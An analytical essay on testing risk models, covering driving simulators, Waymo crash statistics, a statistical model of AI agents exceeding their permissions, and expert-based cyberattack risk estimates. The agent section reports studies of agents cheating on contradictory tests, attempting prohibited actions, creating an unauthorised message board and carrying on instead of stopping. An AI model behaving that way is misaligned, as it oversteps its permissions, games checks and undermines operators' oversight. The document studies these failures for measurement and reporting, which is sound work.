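Here m is the average likelihood for one measurement and w is its weight. In the 2023 version, collisions and leaving the road each had a weight of 2/11, and the other seven measurements had 1/11 each.

| 2023 entry | Speed | Collisions | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.155 |
| Everyone keeps the same speed and direction | 0.074 | 0.345 | 0.287 |
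| Best simulator | 0.445 | 0.893 | 0.645 |
| Copy of the real recording | 0.561 | 1.000 | 0.722 |

Even a perfect copy scores only 0.722 because the histogram combines all the moments of a scene. As a car speeds up from a red light, its speeds fall into several bins.

The best scores are now close to 0.79. In *AutoWorld*, Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart (2026) report 0.7865 for their own simulator and 0.7857 for a rival, RLFTSim. Lu and colleagues list 0.7855 for a third, SMART-R1. The old ceiling of 0.722 for a perfect copy no longer applies, because the measurements have changed since 2023 and Waymo's current leaderboard also covers traffic-light violations.

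A high score is good evidence that a simulator reproduces ordinary driving over eight seconds, because the recordings are held out and the baselines score much lower. But *RLFTSim* (2026) describes a simulator trained with the competition's score as its reward. Even if the test recordings stay hidden during such training, the score becomes a worse guide to any aspect of realism that it leaves out. Cornelisse's *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* also examines what the score misses about human-like driving.

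The score is also very insensitive to crashes. If a simulated car crashes in one of every 1,000 continuations, the collision likelihood falls by about 0.001. With the 2023 weights, the overall score then falls by about 0.0002, a quarter of the gap between AutoWorld and RLFTSim. At 25 miles an hour, a car covers about 0.056 miles in eight seconds, so the simulated car would crash about every 56 miles, or 18,000 times per million miles. The US average is 3.3 police-reported crashes per vehicle per million miles. Even allowing for unreported crashes, the simulated rate would be thousands of times too high.

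Actual simulators have been worse than this. The best 2023 entry had a collision likelihood of 0.893, so its road users probably crashed in roughly a tenth of the continuations. On a different set of recordings, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report a collision rate of 8% for AutoWorld and 24–37% for the simulators they compared it with. Better scores don't always come with fewer crashes. In a comparison in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the simulator with the highest score, 0.755, had a higher collision rate than one that scored 0.725.

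### Why a crash-free test set says so little

More held-out driving of the same kind would hardly help, because serious crashes are so rare. If they happen once per million miles, the expected number in 100,000 miles is 0.1. The chance of seeing none is

e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90

so about nine in ten test sets of this size contain no serious crash. The competition's test set is probably no larger. Its scenes add up to about 100 hours, in which a car averaging 25 miles an hour would cover 2,500 miles. It would take 40 moving vehicles in every scene to reach 100,000, and some scenes overlap.

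The next table gives the chance of a crash-free test under three simulators, when the true rate is one per million miles.

| Simulator's crash rate per million miles | 100,000 miles | 1 million miles | 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ten times too low) | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 (correct) | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 10 (ten times too high) | 37% | 0.005% | practically zero |

A test of 100,000 miles with no crashes is only about 2.5 times as likely under the correct simulator as under the one with ten times too many crashes. That result is slightly more likely under a simulator with too few crashes than under the correct one, and most likely under a simulator in which nobody ever crashes. Ten million miles would contain about ten crashes, but the true rate would still be uncertain by a factor of almost two in either direction.

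Some developers have deliberately made their simulators safer than real traffic. Several 2023 entrants searched for continuations without collisions or deleted those that had them. Montali and colleagues point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers, so this removes events that a realistic simulator should contain. It can also hide crashes that the driverless car caused. They suggest adding more recordings of close calls and crashes, which are scarce in the competition's data.

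Another technique makes crashes more common inside a simulator. If simulated drivers cut in dangerously at 100 times their usual rate, and each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash, the estimated crash rate stays the same but takes far fewer simulated miles to compute. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* reports that a method of this general kind sped up testing by several orders of magnitude. The technique gives a more precise estimate of the simulator's crash rate, but that estimate will still be wrong for real roads if real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulator assumes.

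### The roundabout simulator and its tuned crash rate

Another way to get a realistic crash rate is to calibrate the simulator to recorded crashes. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) did this for a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its simulator, NeuralNDE, had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with a real rate of 1.21. The mix of crash types was also close to that in police reports from 2016 to 2020.

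A neural network trained on roadside recordings first predicts how all the vehicles will move. Left alone, it produces far too many crashes. Whenever it predicts one, the program therefore either lets the crash happen, with some "acceptance probability", or passes the movements to a second network that steers the vehicles apart. Yan and colleagues set the acceptance probability by running the simulation repeatedly and updating

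new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate

If a probability of 50% produced ten crashes per 10,000 kilometres, for example, the next value would be 0.5 × 1.21 / 10, or about 6%. They repeated this until the rates agreed. They then gave each type of crash its own probability:

probability for a type = overall probability × real share of that type / simulated share

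If rear-end crashes made up 40% of simulated crashes but 20% of real ones, their probability would be halved to 3%.

The crash rate and the crash types therefore both result from tuning. If the real rate had been half as high, the same procedure would have matched that too. Without the second network, the crash rate was wrong by several orders of magnitude, so the match with real data isn't evidence that the first network correctly models how crashes arise. Some of the other statistics that Yan and colleagues compared with real data are better evidence.

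| Statistic | How the simulator came to match it |
|---|---|
| Crash rate | Tuned through the acceptance probability |
| Mix of crash types | Tuned through a separate probability for each type |
| Speeds, distances and giving way | Learned from recordings of the same roundabout |
| Distances and time gaps in near misses | Not tuned separately, but the recordings contain near misses |
| Severity of crashes | Not tuned, and compared with police reports |

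Severity is the strongest evidence of the five. Yan and colleagues calculated it from the change in a vehicle's speed on impact, and the calibration did not force it to agree with the police reports. But severity depends partly on the type of crash, which they did tune. Speeds in a roundabout are low, so most crashes there are probably minor, and a simulator could get this roughly right even if it modeled the causes of crashes poorly.

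The near misses are weaker evidence because the network learned from the same roundabout. A harder test would be to use the simulator to predict the crash rate at a second roundabout without changing the acceptance probabilities. Yan and colleagues modeled a roundabout in Germany, but only for normal driving and with a network trained on German recordings. They also simulated a small road network, but the traffic they treated as real in that test came from SUMO, another simulator.

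*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a newer method that tunes the causes of crashes instead of the crashes themselves. Each human error has an adjustable probability, and

frequency of a crash type = sum of (effect of each error on that type × probability of the error)

The method chooses the probabilities that bring these frequencies closest to the recorded ones. This is closer to an explanation, but crash frequencies may not be enough to determine the probability of each error. Suppose distraction and misjudged gaps both lead to side collisions, with equal effects. The crash record then determines only the sum of their probabilities. If a driverless car can avoid most drivers who misjudge a gap but few who are distracted, its predicted crash rate depends on how the modeller divides that sum.

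Any simulator tuned to human crashes has a similar problem once it includes a driverless car. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that people may drive differently around driverless cars, in which case probabilities tuned to human traffic may be wrong.

### What 271 million driverless miles show

On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers in the same areas, up to June 2026.

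| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The estimate in the second row is much more precise because it is based on about 183 crashes.

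The human figures are also partly modelled. Police never hear about many minor crashes, so Waymo assumes 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo also weights the human figures towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust them for time of day. The comparison excludes freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation.

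The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent US research organisation, found a smaller reduction. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is more sceptical and argues that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The size of the reduction depends on which crashes are counted, but both comparisons strongly favour Waymo.

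Crash rates on real roads are much weaker evidence about the accuracy of simulators than about the safety of driverless cars. Suppose a company's simulator predicts 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, the company considers that safe enough, and the real rate turns out to be 0.01. The car is safer than predicted, but the simulator was wrong by a factor of ten. Waymo describes its road data as validating, after deployment, its process for deciding that a car is ready. The data do support that process as a whole, but without a published prediction, nobody outside the company can tell whether its simulations were accurate or overestimated the crash rate.

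Even if there were a predicted rate of serious crashes, three crashes would be a weak test of it, because they would be compatible with any rate from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, a fourteen-fold range. Harms with no recorded cases have no observed rate to compare with a prediction.

### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Simulation mattered more when Waymo had driven fewer miles. In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported on its first million miles without a human driver and cited its reconstructions of fatal crashes as further evidence of safety. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, an average driver would have had an 81% chance of covering that distance without one, so the road data alone provided almost no evidence about serious crashes.

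A reconstruction simulates a real crash again with the driverless car in place of one of the vehicles. This gets around the rarity of crashes, since every case is one. But it covers only crashes that humans had, and a driverless car might also cause new ones:

driverless rate = human rate × share not avoided + rate of new crashes

Later road data can partly test an estimate of the share of fatal crashes that driverless cars would avoid, assuming that fatal crashes resemble other serious ones. Human drivers would have been expected to have 58 serious crashes, and the driverless cars had about three. If reconstructions suggested that the cars would avoid 80% of fatal crashes, they should have had about 12 of the 58, plus any new crashes that a human driver would not have had. The data would therefore count strongly against that estimate. An estimate of 97% would imply about two of the 58 and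 leave room for one new crash. An estimate of 100% would also fit if all three were new. The total can't distinguish between these last two cases, but investigators could judge whether a human driver would have had each crash.

The reconstructions also depend on how the other road users behave. If they keep to their original paths whatever the driverless car does, the simulation has the same flaw as replayed traffic.

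### A prediction the road data could test

A company could test its simulator by tuning it in one city and publishing the crash rates it predicts for the next city before launching there. The simulator would have to beat two simple baselines. For Waymo, one baseline assumes that the rate of injury crashes in the new city will be the same as in Phoenix, and the other assumes that the percentage reduction compared with human drivers will be the same.

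| City | Human drivers | Same rate as Phoenix | Same reduction as Phoenix | Waymo's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.56 | 1.94 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.56 | 1.86 | 0.81 |

Repeating the Phoenix rate is never wrong by more than 0.30 injury crashes per million miles, while assuming the same reduction as in Phoenix overestimates San Francisco's rate almost threefold. A simulator would therefore need to be quite accurate to improve on repeating the Phoenix rate.

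The mix of crash types is a better test of a simulator. Rear-end collisions make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, but almost half of Waymo's. Waymo's cars have had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected of human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end ones. A modeller who tuned a simulator to human crash types and assumed that driverless cars would have the same mix would badly underestimate the share of rear-end crashes. If a simulator tuned only on human traffic produced the shift once a driverless car was added, that would be good evidence that it represents how drivers react to such a car. The Waymo figures are already public, so a modeller could run this as a backtest now and use Waymo's next city for a forward test.

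## Estimating how often AI agents exceed their permissions

Waymo's injury-crash rate in Phoenix was a fairly good guide to its rates in other cities. An AI agent's incident rate may not carry over to other settings as easily, because when an agent tries an action its operator hasn't authorised, whether the action has any effect depends on how well the surrounding system blocks it. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, describes this with a statistical model and checks whether published incident reports and evaluations contain the numbers the model requires.

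### From one attempt to a whole run

The model divides an agent's run into at most K attempts, where K is the agent's budget. An attempt can be a tool call or a conversation turn, provided the modeller fixes the unit in advance. A run ends if the agent completes the task within its permissions, stops safely (by declaring the task impossible or asking a person), or takes an out-of-scope action that has an effect. The last of these counts as an incident. If the environment blocks an out-of-scope attempt, the run continues.

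A hazard is the probability that a run ends in a particular way at a given attempt, provided it hasn't already ended. The hazards compete, because a run that has stopped safely can no longer produce an incident. Let s, g and e be the hazards of completion, safe stopping and an incident, and let h be their sum. (Bouke also allows for a monitor that shuts the run down.) For an incident to happen at attempt t, the run must first survive t − 1 attempts. If the hazards are constant, the probability of that is (1 − h)^(t−1). Multiplying by e and adding up over all K attempts gives

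chance of an incident = (e / h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose s is 5%, g is 3% and e is 2%. The chance of an incident is then 13% within ten attempts and approaches 20% with unlimited attempts. To keep it below 5%, an operator can allow at most two attempts. If five agents had ten attempts each and behaved independently, the chance of at least one incident among them would be about 50%, but independence is doubtful for agents that share a model and a task.

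If the task is impossible, s is zero and the long-run chance of an incident doubles to 40%. If the agent also never stops, an incident is eventually certain. Bouke cites an experiment by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini on contradictory coding tasks, in which GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a human. More frequent stopping would explain this, but the option may also have made the model less inclined to cheat.

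### One rate, two explanations

The incident hazard is itself a product:

e = a × b

Here a is the agent's tendency, the probability that it attempts something out of scope, and b is the environment's yield, the probability that such an attempt takes effect. A rate of 2% could come from a tendency of 20% and a yield of 10%, or from a tendency of 4% and a yield of 50%. As with the yearly incident counts in the first section, neither factor is identifiable from incidents alone.

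No number of held-out runs from the same environment would distinguish between the two explanations. Their predictions differ in an environment that lets 80% of attempts succeed. The table uses the completion and safe-stopping hazards from the example above.

| | Strong tendency | Weak tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency × yield in the original environment | 20% × 10% | 4% × 50% |
| Incident rate per attempt | 2% | 2% |
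| Chance of an incident within ten attempts | 13% | 13% |
| Incident rate per attempt at 80% yield | 16% | 3.2% |
| Chance within ten attempts at 80% yield | 62% | 20% |

A small test in the new environment could therefore be decisive. If 50 single-attempt runs produced eight incidents, that result would be about 1,000 times as probable under the strong tendency as under the weak one.

Recording blocked attempts would also distinguish the two explanations, without changing the environment. Both predict 20 incidents over 1,000 runs, but the strong tendency predicts 180 blocked attempts and the weak one predicts 20. In one evaluation that Bouke describes, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three, so its tendency was 92% and its incident rate was 12%.

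### Whether the tendency stays the same

The predictions of 16% and 3.2% assume that the agent's tendency stays the same when the environment changes. Bouke warns that a and b don't separate the agent's causal contribution from the environment's. An agent's tendency can depend on the tools it has and on whether earlier attempts failed. The yield depends partly on which attempts the agent chooses, so a more skilled agent may get a higher yield in the same environment.

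Suppose an agent's tendency is 20% until the environment blocks it, and 5% afterwards. In a strict environment, many of its recorded attempts come after a block, so the average tendency falls towards 5%. At 80% yield, a tendency of 5% gives a predicted incident rate of 4%, but the true rate on the first attempt would be 16%.

Small changes in instructions can also change how often agents exceed their permissions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested seven models on tasks whose tests contradicted the specification. Five of them cheated, in 88% of their combined runs. After the researchers added one sentence specifying which instruction had priority, no model cheated in 280 runs. Bouke reports a similar result from Ying and colleagues: restoring the original restriction cut the incident rate from 62% to zero, even though the prohibited actions would still have worked.

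Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) came closer to testing the assumption in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave agents the same prompts in two versions of a simulated bank, one that blocked prohibited transfers and one that allowed them. On prompts that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the blocking version and completed one in 41% of cases in the permitting version.

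These figures come from separate conditions, but Bouke treats them as a and a × b from the same runs, which would make the yield 50%. This assumes that the tendency was the same in both versions. If the permitting version let every violation through, the tendency there was only 41%, half the tendency in the blocking version, and the assumption failed. Yu and colleagues instead attribute the gap to attempts that did not go through. Reporting attempts in both versions would have shown which explanation was right.

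Describing a model by a single tendency to exceed its permissions may also be too simple. *RecreationWorld* (2026) counts several kinds of attempted shortcut, whether or not they succeed. GPT-6 Astra ranked second among the tested models for attempts to reach outside networks but lowest for attempts to reach protected files. Its tendency in a new environment would therefore depend on which boundaries it met there.

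Bouke proposes experiments in which the researcher sets the yield, so that developers could publish each model's tendency separately. Randomly assigning runs to several yields and logging every attempt would also test whether the tendency stays constant. The agent makes its first attempt before anything is blocked, so if tendencies matched across yields at first and diverged later, the agent would probably be reacting to feedback. Bouke also suggests predicting incident rates at held-out budgets. Some agents would be told their budget and others would not, since an agent may behave differently when it knows its attempts are running out.

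### What the published record contains

Bouke searched for material from January 2025 to September 2026 and found 102 evaluations that met the audit's criteria. Few of them recorded anything besides the bad outcome.

| Information | Evaluations that provide it, at least in part |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope effects or violations of the specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping, as an outcome in its own right | 26 |
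| Step-by-step records of runs | 26 |
| Blocked attempts, separately from successful ones | 23 |
| Exhausted budgets, separately from other failures | 20 |
| Whether the agent knew its budget | 10 |
| Everything the full model requires | 0 |

When an evaluation groups exhausted budgets with other failures, readers can't tell how many attempts the agent made. Suppose 100 runs have a budget of ten attempts each, ten runs produce an incident on the first attempt, and the evaluation lists the other 90 as failures. The hazard is 10% (ten incidents in 100 attempts) if those 90 runs ended after one attempt, but 1.1% (ten in 910) if they used all ten. The evaluations also count attempts in 17 different units, so a hazard per tool call can't be compared directly with a hazard per minute.

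Of the 22 incident reports, six describe tasks that the agent could not have completed within its permissions, and nine leave this unclear. In 13 cases the agent carried on instead of stopping, and five reports don't mention stopping. In one case, an agent tried to give up eight times but a misconfiguration prevented it, so its hazard of safe stopping was zero.

Twenty of the 22 incidents had an effect outside the agent's permissions, but blocked attempts seldom lead to a public report, so this share could be just as high even if environments blocked 99% of all attempts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is larger, with 487 records, and in 380 of them the agent itself acted. But it lists a campaign of many events as a single record, and it can't be used to count the runs in which nothing went wrong.

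Bouke does extract one striking ratio from OpenAI's report on an incident in which agents set up an unauthorised message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The ratio of the two discussion rates is

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a never-solved task as a solved one. That doesn't make the hazard per attempt 47 times as high. Agents can't finish an impossible task, so they probably made more attempts on each one and had more opportunities to use the board.

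The audit's questions come from Bouke's own model, and answering some of them required judgement. Two readers agreed in only 55% of the incidents on whether the task was possible, mostly because one inferred an answer where the other recorded "unknown". The main finding about evaluations depends less on these judgements, because even when Bouke resolved every unclear answer in the evaluations' favour, no evaluation with step-by-step records met all the model's requirements.

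### What reports would need to include

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already asked developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Bouke's proposed standard adds what the statistics require. An evaluation should:

- define an attempt, state the budget and say whether the agent knows it;
- record safe stopping and exhausted budgets separately from failure;
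- log blocked attempts separately from successful ones;
- release step-by-step records, or at least counts of each event by attempt.

The minimum list for incident reports is shorter. It covers whether the task was possible within the agent's permissions, whether the agent could stop and whether it tried to, how many agents took part, and when the incident happened, was discovered and became public. It also includes the kind of weakness in the environment that allowed the effect, but not the number of attempts the environment blocked. A report with only these items would help investigators understand the incident, but it wouldn't be enough to calculate the tendency or the yield.

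Laws on reporting AI incidents mostly cover those that cause harm. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents within two days if they disrupt critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies and 15 days otherwise. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm and so leaves out near misses. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also covers one kind of event that need not cause harm, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and so materially increases catastrophic risk. New York adopted the same definition.

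The EU reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) notes that amendments delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. The Act also requires operating logs to be kept for at least six months but does not specify what they must record about an agent's use of tools. Regulators could therefore receive every report the law requires and still not know the incident rate, since ten reports might come from a thousand runs or a billion. Sidhu and colleagues describe proposals to require reports of near misses too, which would reveal some blocked attempts but give companies and regulators more reports to handle.

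### Predicting behaviour and finding its cause

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, face the same problem with more hidden quantities. They propose a system that would monitor a deployed AI system's inputs and actions, but not its internals. From these it would estimate three hidden risk states, one each for the AI system's data, hardware and model, then adjust whichever component seemed responsible for a problem.

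They propose testing its predictions of behaviour on held-out interactions, and testing its estimates of hidden risk separately. For the second test, researchers would degrade one component, such as the data, while keeping the others as constant as possible. The data rating should then rise, while the other two stay fairly steady.

A monitor can predict behaviour well and still attribute risk to the wrong component. Suppose the observed behaviour depends only on the sum of data risk and model risk. If the monitor's prior variance for data risk is four times that for model risk, it will attribute four-fifths of any estimated change to the data, whatever the real cause. Testing it on held-out interactions of the same kind would not reveal the error.

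Banerjee and Raju prove that observations can separate the sources, at least for small changes, if each source affects behaviour in a way that no combination of the others can imitate. An agent's tendency and its environment's yield fail this condition when only incidents are on record. In logarithms,

log e = log a + log b

so a 10% increase in either one has exactly the same effect on the incident rate. Logging all attempts adds a measurement that depends on a alone, and the condition then holds.

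Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY experimentally. In their worked example, the monitor gives a medical assistant's data a risk rating of 0.977, but they chose the underlying numbers by hand to show the calculation. The proposed test of hidden risks also needs care, because changing one component may change how the system uses another. For example, a weaker model might rely more on unreliable documents, which could raise the data rating even though the researchers had changed only the model.

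## Risk models for AI-assisted cyberattacks and unprecedented harms

Researchers can deliberately degrade one part of an AI system to test whether a monitor detects the change, but they can't run such experiments on criminal hackers, and nobody would cause a catastrophe to test a forecast of one. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, still estimates such risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments.

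### From the steps of an attack to a yearly loss

For each kind of attack, the model calculates

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances that each step works. The modellers use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, to split the attack into steps, and assume that the attack fails if any step fails. In a ransomware attack on a small business, the attacker must run code on the victim's machines, gain administrator rights and collect files worth a ransom, among other things. Murray and colleagues put the chances of success at these three steps at 50%, 70% and 90%, assuming in each case that the earlier steps worked. An attacker therefore gets through all three about 32% of the time.

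These baseline numbers describe attackers who get no real help from AI. They come from historical rates and case studies where available, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each scenario. The data are sparse because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. According to the notes for the three estimates above, the source material for each is weak.

To account for AI, the modellers pick about five tasks of increasing difficulty from a benchmark, either Cybench or BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ask experts to suppose that a given task is the hardest an AI system can reliably do, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that system is to succeed at each step. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two.

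A computer combines the experts' answers by repeated random draws, much as in the AI 2027 simulation, except that each draw takes all its values from one expert's ranges. The spread of losses reflects the experts' uncertainty and disagreement, so more draws describe their opinions more precisely but add no evidence about attacks.

| Part of the model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| List of steps | Judgement, guided by MITRE ATT&CK |
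| Baseline numbers | Historical data where available, otherwise judgement |
| Benchmark results of current AI | Measurement |
| What each benchmark level means for an attack | Judgement, by human experts or a language model |
| Spread around each estimate | Curves fitted to the estimators' stated ranges |

The curves were fitted to opinions rather than to data on attacks. Nobody has calibrated the whole model to losses from AI-assisted attacks, so there is no good fit to past events to serve as evidence for it.

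### How much depends on the estimators

Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI on ransomware attacks against small businesses. To cover all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts. In seven scenarios, the expected loss was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by governments.

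Part of that decrease came from the way the language model expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the method uses a distribution whose mean is

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Murray and colleagues report that the experts simulated by the language model often gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which lowered the expected loss. For example, suppose the baseline for damage runs from $1 million to $20 million, with a best guess of $2 million and a mean of $4.8 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the range to $1–5 million, the mean falls to $2.3 million, and AI seems to have halved the damage.

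In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Underestimating two quantities by 70% each makes the total 11 times too low. Both groups used the same equations, but their estimates of the total increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

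### Three falsified estimates

SaferAI also tested whether expert review would catch bad baseline numbers. The team changed three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the scenario to a reviewer. They warned him that some values might be falsified but didn't say which.

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
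| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting files | 90% | 25% | Not a significant obstacle for attackers |

The reviewer objected to all three altered estimates, and each time his view was closer to the original. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works, at least for cyberattacks. The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the test involved only one expert, who knew to look for errors, and the published comments cover only the three altered steps. A reviewer who found most estimates a little high would have objected to the first two anyway, so we would need his comments on the nine unaltered steps to rule that out. The test also shows only that he and the modellers held similar views, and both could be wrong.

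Still, reviewing each step can catch errors that checking the total would miss. The falsified values lower the chance of completing all three steps only from 32% to 19%, because the low figure for collecting files and the two high figures partly cancel out. If the team had falsified just the first two, the chance would have risen to 69%.

### A network built around risk thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks differently from SaferAI. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probability of another. SaferAI's networks mostly follow one attack from start to finish and express the result in money. The paper instead starts from a threshold, such as "intolerable" risk, and works back to the AI capabilities, attackers and defences that could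 lead to it. An example network for phishing connects factors such as AI's command of language and a company's email filter to the chance that an employee opens a malicious email.

The proposal would treat an expert's opinion as if it were a small data set, with a size that depends on the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert thinks employees open 30% of such emails, and the modeller gives this opinion the weight of 20 emails. A company then records 50 real emails, of which employees opened five. A simple way to combine them gives

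(0.30 × 20 + 5) / (20 + 50) = 16%

If the opinion had the weight of 200 emails, the estimate would be 26%. The choice of weight matters less as data accumulate, but it may matter indefinitely for an event that has never happened.

The proposal says that fitting data and getting experts to agree will not be enough to validate such a network. It suggests several further checks, including whether the network leaves out important variables and whether it predicts new incidents from earlier data. Only the prediction check would be a held-out test. A yearly loss in dollars is easier to test this way than the label "intolerable", which depends partly on what society will accept. A tester could instead check a node in the middle of the network, such as how often employees open malicious emails.

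Larger networks also need many more probabilities. A node with ten causes, each either present or absent, can need 1,024 of them. The arrows can't form loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

### Substitutes for outcomes

Members of both projects helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a September report based on a workshop with 22 experts. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out that nobody can show a risk model is valid without testing it against real outcomes, but these models exist to help people prevent those outcomes. They answer in part that a risk model only has to help people make reasonable decisions, not predict the future perfectly. A model can still fail this lower standard, for example by ranking two safeguards in the wrong order, which will lead to a bad decision.

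Without outcomes to test against, a modeller can use sensitivity analysis, changing an input and recording how far the result moves. In SaferAI's formula, doubling any of the four factors doubles the loss, so the inputs with the widest ranges matter most. If damage could range from $100,000 to $10 million, while the chance of success is between 20% and 40%, researchers should study damage first. But sensitivity analysis can't reveal a route of attack that the modeller left out. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether different experts' estimates rank the factors in the same order. They acknowledge that a stable ranking would show only that the model is coherent.

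Randomised trials can test individual parts of a risk model. Researchers give some volunteers an AI system, withhold it from others and compare how many in each group complete a step of an attack. METR ran a similar trial with software developers. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such trials, which would make the trials forward tests of the model.

A risk model can give the wrong overall estimate even if each of its parts passes validation. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of all companies have weak defences, and each step works 80% of the time against them. The other half have strong defences, and each step works 20% of the time. A trial of any single step across all companies would find a success rate of 50%, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. The true chance of completing the attack is 16%, because a company that fails at one step is more likely to fail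 at the next. SaferAI's method allows for this in principle by estimating how likely each step is to succeed once the earlier ones have. A trial to check those estimates would have to let volunteers continue through the whole attack, and it still would not measure how many criminals will attempt one.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend comparing several models with different assumptions. Two models may produce different estimates of the yearly loss but both show that one safeguard prevents more harm than another, which may be all a decision-maker needs. However, models that rely on the same benchmarks, threat reports and small group of experts can be wrong in the same way. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers average several models and give more weight to those with greater predictive skill. Measuring that skill requires observed outcomes, so for unprecedented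 harms researchers would again have to set the weights by judgement.

The last substitute is data from a similar hazard. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses the example of a warehouse that introduces AI-driven robots. The modeller borrows the distribution for ordinary robots and adds a small probability, ε, of an extreme failure:

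distribution with AI = (1 − ε) × ordinary distribution + ε × extreme distribution

Experts choose ε and the shape of the extreme part until data on the AI system arrive. Those data will test the ordinary part long before they test the extreme one, just as a short crash-free test is weak evidence about a driverless car's rate of serious crashes. Yet the shape of the extreme part can matter a great deal. With the type of curve Perrier suggests, raising the shape parameter from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the average extreme loss five times as large. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, the obvious lookalike is attacks without AI, which SaferAI already uses as its baseline.

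### What quiet years can rule out

If a kind of disaster has never happened, the quiet years are themselves data. Murray and colleagues remark that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. To see how high such a bound is, suppose that a disaster has the same probability p each year, independently of other years. Then

chance of n quiet years = (1 − p)ⁿ

We can rule out a value of p at 95% confidence if it would make the quiet record less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains is

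p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Quiet years | Highest yearly probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

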